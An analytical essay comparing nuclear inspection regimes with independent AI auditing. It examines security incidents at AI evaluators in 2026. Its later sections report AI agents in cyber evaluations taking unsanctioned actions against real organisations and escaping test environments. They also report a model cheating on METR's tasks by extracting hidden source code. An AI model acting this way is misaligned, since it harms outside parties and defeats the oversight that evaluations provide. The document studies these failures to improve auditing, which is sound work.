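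The right to refuse inspectors protects a state from spies, but it also lets the state remove the inspectors most likely to catch violations. On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said they made up about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors assigned to the country (Grossi, 2023, *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*). He called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented" but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

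Iran's foreign ministry described the withdrawal as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). By that account, the inspectors were excluded because of a dispute between governments, not because of their own conduct.

INFCIRC/153 does provide a remedy for repeated refusals that impede inspections, but it depends on the Board, a political body, agreeing to act. Grossi told reporters in November that the exclusions were a "very serious blow" to the agency's work (Reuters, *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says*, 2023), but the Board took no action against Iran at its meeting that month (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*).

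A lab with a similar veto could do the same damage without breaking any rule. Suppose five evaluators can audit Alder, and two of them understand its training system well. A random draw picks one of those two 40% of the time. If Alder can veto one of the two, the chance falls to 25%, and if it can veto both, the chance falls to zero. Labs can have good reasons to reject an auditor, such as the auditor's recent job at a rival. An AI regulator could ask for the reason, rule on it within days and publish the number of refusals. It could also decide beforehand what happens when a lab runs out of acceptable auditors, such as delaying the release.

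### Intelligence gathering through the UN inspections of Iraq

Host states' fear of spies has some basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent and paid for almost all its headquarters staff and inspectors, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by its successor, UNMOVIC. UNSCOM also depended on member states for equipment and, until 1996, for part of its funding.

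In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect information on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the previous month. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept Iraqi radio traffic, but said that UNSCOM had requested this and that UN resolutions called for such help. Officials also blamed Iraq for the overlap, saying that the same units guarded both the president and the illegal weapons. The Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

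A more serious charge followed on 2 March, when the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used them to listen to Iraqi commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that this operation, unlike the earlier one, reportedly took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons. UNSCOM's chairman, his predecessor and the UN secretary-general all denied knowing about it. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but maintained that all of it served UNSCOM's mission. He declined to say whether UNSCOM had been left uninformed.

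Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspections in 1998, before the spying reports appeared, but the reports made it harder to restart inspections under the same organisation. Iraq had complained for years that UNSCOM collected intelligence for hostile governments, and the reports made that complaint look reasonable to others. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported in January 1999 that France wanted a system that didn't rely on officials lent by governments.

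The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with UNMOVIC, which hired its staff on UN contracts. A panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had recommended this. According to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the panel also proposed that the commission's relationship with intelligence services be "one-way only", meaning that it could accept tips but give nothing back. The Institute for Science and International Security objected that inspectors need to send some information out, for instance to ask the country that sold a suspicious machine what it was for.

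An AI auditor would meet the same difficulty. If Birch finds a prompt that defeats Alder's filter and suspects that it also works on rival models, a strict one-way rule would stop Birch from warning the rivals. A narrow exception for urgent security flaws, with a record that Alder can inspect, seems better than a complete ban. The more basic lesson from UNSCOM is that an auditor's borrowed staff and tools could leak secrets without anyone at the auditor intending it. This might happen if Birch accepted staff on loan from a government that also runs an intelligence service, or used a rival lab's model to read Alder's incident records.

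UNSCOM was useful despite these problems. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq halted some secret missile projects once regular monitoring was in place, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. The harm from a compromised inspector therefore includes the loss of later inspections.

### Iran's accusations and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. Iran accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of preparing the ground for the attack with a biased report, and accused the agency of passing the names of nuclear scientists to Israel. Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli files, which outsiders could not check. Grossi rejected the idea that his report had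 caused the war. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. Some came back in August, but not to the bombed sites.

Seventeen months after the strikes, the position had not changed. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency had asked a few days earlier for "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The only inspections in the previous quarter took place at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

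The two sides disagree about whether the duty to admit inspectors still applies after an attack. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran replies that it can't allow normal inspections while it is under military threat, especially since a new war began in February 2026. It told the agency the same about talks on monitoring, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, presents Iran's argument and quotes a description of the demand as "irrational". At the November meeting, Iran's ambassador said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would be blaming the victim, according to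 Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

The public record doesn't show whether the agency leaked anything, but the episode shows that an unproven accusation can stop an inspection. A host can also use such an accusation as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its fear of leaks is real. An AI auditor could prepare for such a charge by keeping a tamper-evident record of who opened which file. If Alder then accused Birch of a leak, a third party could check the record while the audit continued with other staff. The IAEA has procedures for alleged breaches of confidentiality, which its Board reviews, but it can't make Iran accept the outcome.

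### Sharing equipment with a distrustful host

The hidden antennas reported in Iraq illustrate the general problem that each side has reason to doubt inspection equipment the other supplies. The host needs to check that a device won't transmit the host's secrets, which arms-control specialists call certification. The inspector needs to check that the host hasn't rigged the device to give a reassuring answer, which they call authentication. Once the device has measured something secret, the host won't let the inspector take it home for examination.

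One solution is to build more units than anyone needs. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical detectors. The inspector picks five at random to take apart, then picks one of the other five for the real measurement. If taking a unit apart always exposes tampering, the host's chances are as follows.

| Units the host has rigged | Chance that the inspector finds one | Chance that a rigged unit makes the measurement undetected |
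|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The host's odds can never be better than one in ten, and to get those odds it must accept an even chance of being caught. If the inspector supplies the equipment, the host can use random selection too, by taking apart a random share of the units to look for transmitters. Random selection protects both sides because neither knows beforehand which unit will be chosen. It works less well against a change buried inside a chip, which an expert examining the chip may miss.

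Alder and Birch could buy the machines for an audit this way. A server with leading AI chips can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so sacrificing five is expensive for an auditor but not for a lab that spends billions on computing. The measurement machine would then stay at a guarded site until both sides had wiped it.

### Information barriers and the UK-Norway exercises

Even a detector that nobody has tampered with can reveal secrets to an inspector who sees its full reading, because a warhead's radiation carries information about its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the full reading but shows only an agreed answer, usually a green or red light.

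Britain and Norway began working on information barriers together in 2007. The partnership was unusual because Norway has no nuclear weapons and, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain may not help it acquire any. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries therefore swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling its bombs, Britain played the non-nuclear inspector, and a source of radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. Engineers from both countries had designed the barrier together, so that each side understood what was in it. A later version checked for plutonium with the mix of isotopes used in weapons.

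Joint design gives each side some confidence in the device, but a green light shows only that an item passed the tests the designers chose. Those tests may not distinguish a warhead from a lump of weapons-grade plutonium in a box, and adding more tests to tell them apart makes the device more complicated and harder to check. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make certification and authentication difficult for this reason. The device also still holds the secret reading, which a hidden fault could expose.

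### Comparing warheads without recording the design

The same three physicists and computer scientists proposed adapting the zero-knowledge proof to a physical object, so that the equipment never records the secret. They tested the idea in calculations in their second paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a version and tried it on blocks of metal, as described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016).

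The equipment consists of a neutron beam and a row of gel-filled tubes. Neutrons that pass through the object form bubbles in the tubes, and the number of bubbles depends on how much material was in the way. The bubble counts across the tubes therefore form a crude picture of the object, which the host wants to hide.

Suppose 1,200 bubbles would form in a tube with nothing in front of it, but a genuine warhead lets through only enough neutrons to form 400. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that tube with 800 bubbles. When a genuine warhead is in the beam, another 400 form, bringing the total to 1,200. Every other tube also reaches 1,200, because the host has preloaded each one with the number it would otherwise lack. The inspector sees the same count in every tube, just as if the tubes had started empty and there had been no warhead. If the object is a fake that lets more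 neutrons through, the tube might reach 1,300, and the inspector sees that something is wrong.

Random variation in the count doesn't reveal the secret either. Counts of this kind vary by roughly the square root of their average, so the tube will usually show between about 1,165 and 1,235 bubbles. The size of this variation depends only on the average total of 1,200, not on how many of the bubbles come from the host and how many from the warhead.

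The host could still cheat by preparing tubes to match a fake. The inspector therefore has one warhead that it already trusts, perhaps because it came off a deployed missile of the inspector's choosing, and decides at random which set of tubes to use on which object. If the host swaps in a fake with matching tubes, it must hope that the inspector happens to pair them. With *n* objects including the trusted one, and a chance β that a mismatch escapes notice, Philippe and colleagues show that the host gets away with cheating with probability at most

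$$\frac{1}{n}+\beta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With ten objects and β at 10%, a cheating host has a 19% chance of escaping detection. Repeating the test with fresh tubes and a fresh random choice reduces this to 3.6% after two rounds and 0.7% after three. With only two objects, the host has at least a 50% chance in the first round. The inspector's confidence in that case is 50% after one round and 95% after five (Glaser, 2015).

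The researchers arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in a pattern that stood in for a warhead, and placed seven tubes behind it. They then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones.

| Object tested | Chance of so large a deviation from an identical object |
|---|---|
| Identical pattern | 47% |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
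| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious, but the result for the last was borderline. It would have passed if the two sides had agreed to reject only results that a genuine object would produce less than 1% of the time. A 5% rule would have caught it but would also reject one genuine warhead in twenty. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests or a stricter criterion for differences this small. They used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how well it would detect a skilled fake.

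*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already raised practical objections to the 2014 proposal. They point out that the method shows only that objects match, so if the trusted warhead is an empty container, ten empty containers will pass. Somebody has to establish by other means that the trusted warhead is genuine and then guard it between inspections.

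A failed test can also leak information. If someone places a genuine warhead slightly off centre, the tubes show the edges of its parts. Even misalignments too small to notice can leak information that adds up over many tests. At worst, the operator forgets to switch on the beam, and the tubes show the host's secret preparation in full. The protocol protects the host only when the test goes as planned, whereas an information barrier still hides the reading when it shows a red light.

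Marleau and colleagues do think the protocol's rule that the inspector chooses after the host has finished preparing deserves wider use. This would be simple to copy in an AI audit. Alder could declare that twenty servers run the same model, and Birch could then choose which ones to test and which to send back to customers. If Alder had put a tamer model on ten of the twenty, a test of five servers picked at random would include only servers with the tamer model 1.6% of the time. But Birch would still need a way to tell the two models apart, such as a fingerprint of the weights from a secure enclave.

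### Second inspectorates

The Sandia team also notes that an ordinary zero-knowledge proof convinces only the verifier who takes part in it, because the verifier and prover could have made up the transcript together. In arms control, other countries want evidence that the host and inspector didn't collude.

Some countries deal with this by having two inspectorates. Euratom has inspected civil nuclear material in the European Community, now the EU, since before the IAEA's current agreements existed. The British protocol, from when Britain belonged to Euratom, let Euratom's inspectors accompany the IAEA's on many visits. Each organisation draws its own conclusions, but since 1992 they have shared equipment and divided some of the work to save money, so one faulty instrument or missed check is more likely to mislead both.

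Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Inspectors from a worried neighbour have little reason to hide a finding. But the two countries could agree to overlook each other's secret programmes, so the IAEA inspects both as well.

Rival labs could inspect one another in a similar way, since Elm's engineers would be skilled and eager to find a flaw in Alder's model. But Alder would least want to show its training methods to those engineers, and both labs might prefer not to disclose a danger that all their models share. ABACC's arrangement suggests pairing any such scheme with an outside inspector who doesn't gain from the labs' common interests. That inspector would need its own instruments and the right to publish independently, because otherwise it might only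 repeat the labs' findings.

### Inspectors who stay at one plant

The closest nuclear equivalent of an embedded evaluator is the resident inspector of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC normally keeps at least two at each operating nuclear power site, where they have offices, walk around the plant and attend its meetings. It has long limited an inspector's stay at one site to seven years, to keep inspectors from becoming loyal to a plant as they grow familiar with it.

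Seven years is longer than the five that American law allows an audit partner, and much longer than Apollo Research's four-month embedded pilot. The NRC can tolerate a long stay partly because the plant has little control over the inspector's career. The NRC hires, pays and reassigns its own people, and it recovers most of its costs from fees that the law requires plant owners to pay. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's pooled fee than to a contract between a lab and its evaluator.

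An on-site inspector can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had, over several years, eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant had resident inspectors for most of that time, but the damage was under insulation in an area that people could enter only during shutdowns, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection. Stationing an evaluator permanently at a lab would likewise be of little use if the evaluator can't see the most sensitive training runs or stop a release.

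The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can rotate inspectors more easily than an AI audit body can rotate evaluators. It can move an inspector to any of about fifty other sites, and knowledge of one plant's pumps does little harm at the next. An AI evaluator who moved from one developer to a rival would carry secrets along, and the field has too few trained people to leave long gaps between postings.

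### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Much nuclear inspection works because material obeys a simple balance:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}.$$

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110 left. If inspectors measure 109.2, they can ask whether measurement error explains the missing 0.8 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so it knows roughly how large a gap should worry it.

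Inspectors can't detect the theft of model weights by taking inventory, as they can with nuclear material. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so a count of Alder's files would be correct after any number of thefts. Seals on the machines would show whether somebody had opened a cabinet, but not whether somebody had sent the file out over the network. Inspectors can count AI chips and measure how much data leaves a building, which is why proposals for AI treaties often concentrate on hardware. They can learn from these measurements what a lab could have done, but little about what its model does.

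Stolen model weights can also be put to use sooner than stolen nuclear material. The IAEA estimates that turning stolen material into a weapon would take between about a week and a year, depending on its form, and plans its inspections so that governments have a chance to respond. Someone with stolen weights and suitable machines could run the model the same day, so discovering the theft a month later would help much less. Safeguards for weights therefore have to prioritize preventing leaks over detecting them.

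Inspectors can lose track of even countable material. In June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough by the IAEA's standard for around ten bombs if enriched further. The agency knew the amount because it had been measuring the stock. Since the strikes on Iran that month, it has been unable to check where the uranium is, and better accounting methods wouldn't help without access.

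AI regulators can get access more easily than the IAEA can, because a lab is subject to its government's laws, whereas a sovereign state can expel inspectors and accept the diplomatic consequences. A government could require a lab to admit inspectors it dislikes, forbid a release until they have finished, and prosecute anyone who destroys their records. The government would lose most of this advantage if it depended on the lab for military or economic reasons, or if the lab could move the work abroad.

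Model weights are information, so in some ways they are more like a warhead design than like uranium. Their theft is worse in one respect, because a country that steals a warhead design must still obtain the plutonium and build the bomb, while stolen weights require no comparable step. Methods for inspecting warheads are therefore a more relevant precedent for protecting weights than methods for inspecting uranium, but they have been tested less. No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, so information barriers and zero-knowledge comparisons have been tested only in exercises and on laboratory fakes, never against a state with a real reason to cheat.

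## Leaks and containment failures at AI auditors

Attackers have already probed the defences of AI auditors. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI agents can do without human help, had two security incidents in spring 2026 and described both on 31 August. METR (2026) believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either, but treats them as near-misses.

### The stolen key and the second attack

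In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server held an API key, a code that lets software use AI models through an account, in this case METR's account for public models. An AI had written most of the app on the server, and a flaw in the app silently disabled its login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker took the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not bear the loss because the model's developer had supplied the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

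Free credits also delayed the discovery, because METR had no bill to question and no way to cap spending on that kind of key. Evaluators routinely generate huge amounts of traffic and see odd error messages, so METR's staff were used to signs that might have alarmed another company.

When METR realised the traffic was theft, it revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. It then tightened its rules on keeping METR keys or data on personal machines, introduced a security review for apps that researchers put online, and added spending alerts where it could.

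In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR saw them probe its public systems, largely using AI agents, and try to trick its staff into revealing passwords. It turned off nearly all its public services and cut its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

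During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a query tool behind the web page where it publishes transcripts. A bug in the tool could have given visitors unpublished data, and the database wrongly included some outputs from sensitive models. METR took the tool down early in the attack but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found the bug and reported it for a bounty. The attackers had tried the tool in passing. METR sees no sign that they discovered the bug, and thinks it highly unlikely that they could have found and downloaded the sensitive transcripts without triggering an error message. METR reached this conclusion itself, though it investigated with outside security consultants.

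### Sorting data by sensitivity

METR divides what it holds into four tiers.

| Tier | Data | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results already released | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models only | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or with a model's hidden reasoning | Keys to private models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards |
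| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents at labs | None |

Staff can easily use the first two tiers, while METR restricts the other two to the people who need them. This limited the damage in March, because the researcher had no access to the upper tiers and so the thief couldn't reach them through that server. It partly failed in May, because somebody had put third-tier outputs into a second-tier database. The tiers rank data by how much harm a leak would do, but thieves may have other priorities, as with the $600,000 key, which was in the second tier.

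METR had taken precautions to protect secrets before these incidents. In February, METR (2026) described giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and about denying that they have access to a model, since a later refusal to answer would then reveal that they do. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs, which protects the labs' secrets but limits what its researchers can tell the public.

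By then METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant checks whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also tests whether the controls work over a period of months. Neither does much to protect a key that a researcher has copied to a private server. Since the attacks, METR has hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, shut down old infrastructure, made its credentials expire sooner and started monitoring for unusual key use.

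### Models that acted outside their tests

An auditor that leaks no secrets can still fail to contain a model's dangerous capabilities. To measure how well a model can attack computers, evaluators give it a simulated network to break into, often with the developer's safety filters switched off. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a commercial firm that tests models' hacking ability for leading labs, each reported that containment had failed and that models had acted on real systems outside the simulation.

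AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

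The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it had not told them which uses were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed its limits to finish the task. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm, but they acknowledge that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in those cases depended on alert people outside the institute.

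Irregular's environment was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the lab found out by searching 141,006 of its past evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

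| | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic's models at Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberate | By mistake |
| Runs examined | 122 | 141,006 |
| Runs in which models acted on real outside systems | 10 | 6 |
| Time from first incident to discovery | About three days | About three months |
| How it came to light | Security monitoring | A search of old transcripts |
| Response after discovery | All runs stopped within about an hour | All Anthropic's cyber evaluations stopped the same day |

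Anthropic initially reached two victims, and neither had noticed anything. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its own staff missed the problem because models in these tests constantly launch attacks, so an attack on a real target looks much like the thousands of permitted ones in the logs. Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It has disabled the faulty test, expanded manual review and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It reports no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems or obtained a customer's data, so the people harmed had no part in the audit.

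The institute now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test, and is building monitoring that can block an action during a run. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks evaluators who use models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default, check that it is off before every evaluation, and make sure the task can be solved. Prompts should instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than say it has no access, and a live monitor should end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

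These precautions also limit what the audit can find. An evaluator who cuts off a model's internet access can't see what the model would do with it, and so may underestimate the danger. For this reason, the institute intends to keep some access under finer controls.

### One vendor and three labs

The same fault at Irregular affected three labs. On 27 July, Anthropic told the firm what it had found. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, and blamed a configuration error by Irregular. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already made public.

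Anthropic attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepts that either company could have caught it, while Irregular traces the problem to a single test in which an invented company's name matched a real web address. But Anthropic's three incidents occurred in three different tests, only one of which involved a matching name, so the fault was probably wider than Irregular's summary suggests. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked about Meta's own safeguards and monitoring, on the view that a lab remains responsible for a model it hands to a contractor.

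Suppose each testing firm has a 2% chance per year of leaving an environment open by mistake. If three labs use three separate firms, the chance that all of them are affected in the same year is 0.0008%. If they share one firm, it is 2%. Sharing doesn't raise the expected number of affected labs, and it lowers the chance of any incident from about 6% to 2%, but any incident then affects all three labs. A regulator that compared the labs' test results for anomalies would find the same flaw in each, and a back-check run in the same environment would repeat it. If the firm has to suspend its tests, several labs lose an evaluator at once. A thief who broke into the firm might also get keys to several unreleased models.

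A shared vendor can at least warn its other customers. Irregular knew which of them had used the environment, and OpenAI heard about the problem two days after Irregular did. If each lab had hired its own firm, the other labs might not have known to look.

Reviews of such failures are becoming concentrated in the same way. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts from its own incidents, and the UK institute was arranging for METR to review its failure. METR was a reasonable choice for each of them, but together these arrangements would leave sensitive records from two leading labs and a government evaluator with one small organisation that attackers had already targeted that spring.

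### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Information can also reach an auditor without the lab's approval, or with approval that the lab later disputes. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the allegedly shared information may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

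OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that they had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

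Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that the company had told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" while Korbak tried to follow them.

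Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang says her case had nothing to do with outside groups. By her account, the company gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about a new model design to the press.

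Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the policies and what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information without having decided how it applies to an investigator it has invited to examine a security failure. Almost everything useful to such an investigator is sensitive. METR's own classification puts internal incidents in the top tier, but the tiers cover how METR's staff handle a document once they have it, not whether an OpenAI employee should send it.

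That uncertainty affects an audit even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees who don't know what they're allowed to disclose will tell an auditor less, and the auditor will rarely know what they left out. A lab with vague rules could also tolerate helpful conversations for months, then punish them as leaks once the findings became embarrassing. The available evidence doesn't show that OpenAI did this, but employees can't rule it out in advance, and the risk falls on the staff the auditor most needs to hear from.

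The researchers asked OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety groups. A workable rule would probably name who can approve the release of each type of information and promise a quick answer in unforeseen cases. If both sides also kept a record of what they exchanged, they could rely on it in a later dispute instead of on memories of a phone call. The letter's recipients included the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board. A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had asked OpenAI what role this committee had played in overseeing the company's work with independent auditors.

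The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing what auditors could see. They urged the company to keep the public promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

### Why these incidents don't give a leak rate

None of the incidents at METR, the UK institute or Irregular involved the theft of model weights. The thief who stole METR's key could use public models but not copy them, and lost access when METR replaced the key. A stolen key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be much worse. The lab could still cancel it, but only after somebody noticed the theft, and the March theft lasted three weeks. An enclave that keeps the weights from the auditor doesn't prevent this kind of misuse if a thief can use the auditor's key to query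 the model inside.

The absence of weight thefts in this section is weak evidence that auditors would keep weights safe. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, so they held no weights that could be stolen.

The counts of known incidents are also incomplete. Anthropic's first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The first search found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs, while four incidents in the second is about one per 120 million transcripts. Neither figure measures how often evaluators fail, because the wider search presumably covered a lot of work in which such an incident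 was unlikely, and both searches covered only Anthropic's models. The UK institute's figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, comes from a single test with unusually permissive settings.

The number of leaks an auditor discloses also depends on whether anyone looks for them and whether the auditor chooses to publish them. Suppose one auditor, Birch, has four leaks in a year, discovers two and publishes both, while another, Cedar, has ten, discovers two and publishes neither. Birch's public record looks worse, although Cedar leaked more than twice as often. METR learned of the May campaign from a tip and of the bug from a stranger, and chose to publish an account of both. A lab that chose its auditor by counting such disclosures would penalise auditors for being candid.

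The same records can't show that auditors leak more than labs do. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that OpenAI itself ran. Anthropic's review of its internal evaluations also found that its models had exploited badly configured test environments, though without breaking into outside systems. The Irregular incidents could be counted as failures by either Irregular or the labs, since Irregular built the environment and the labs supplied the models with their usual filters off.

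A fair comparison would need labs and auditors to report the same kinds of incident, how much testing they had done and how hard they had searched for failures. An outside team could also try to break into both, using the same methods for the same amount of time. Equal numbers of successful break-ins would not mean equal danger, because an intruder could steal model weights from a lab, while most auditors have so far held only keys and transcripts.

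## What contracts, funding and careers show about AI auditors' independence

Capture and collusion leave few traces, unlike a stolen key, which shows up in logs and bills. Outsiders therefore usually have to judge an auditor's independence by what it stands to gain or lose. For AI auditors, that means examining their contracts with the labs, their funders, and their staff's past and possible future employers.

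### A report that needed OpenAI's approval

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol begins with a warning about METR's independence. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

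OpenAI approved the report even though it contained the embarrassing finding that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its test tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

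The public can infer little from one approved report about how a lab uses its right of approval, because it never sees the reports the lab blocks. If a lab approves nine mildly critical reports and blocks an alarming one, the public sees only the nine, and the lab seems to tolerate criticism.

### The embedded contracts

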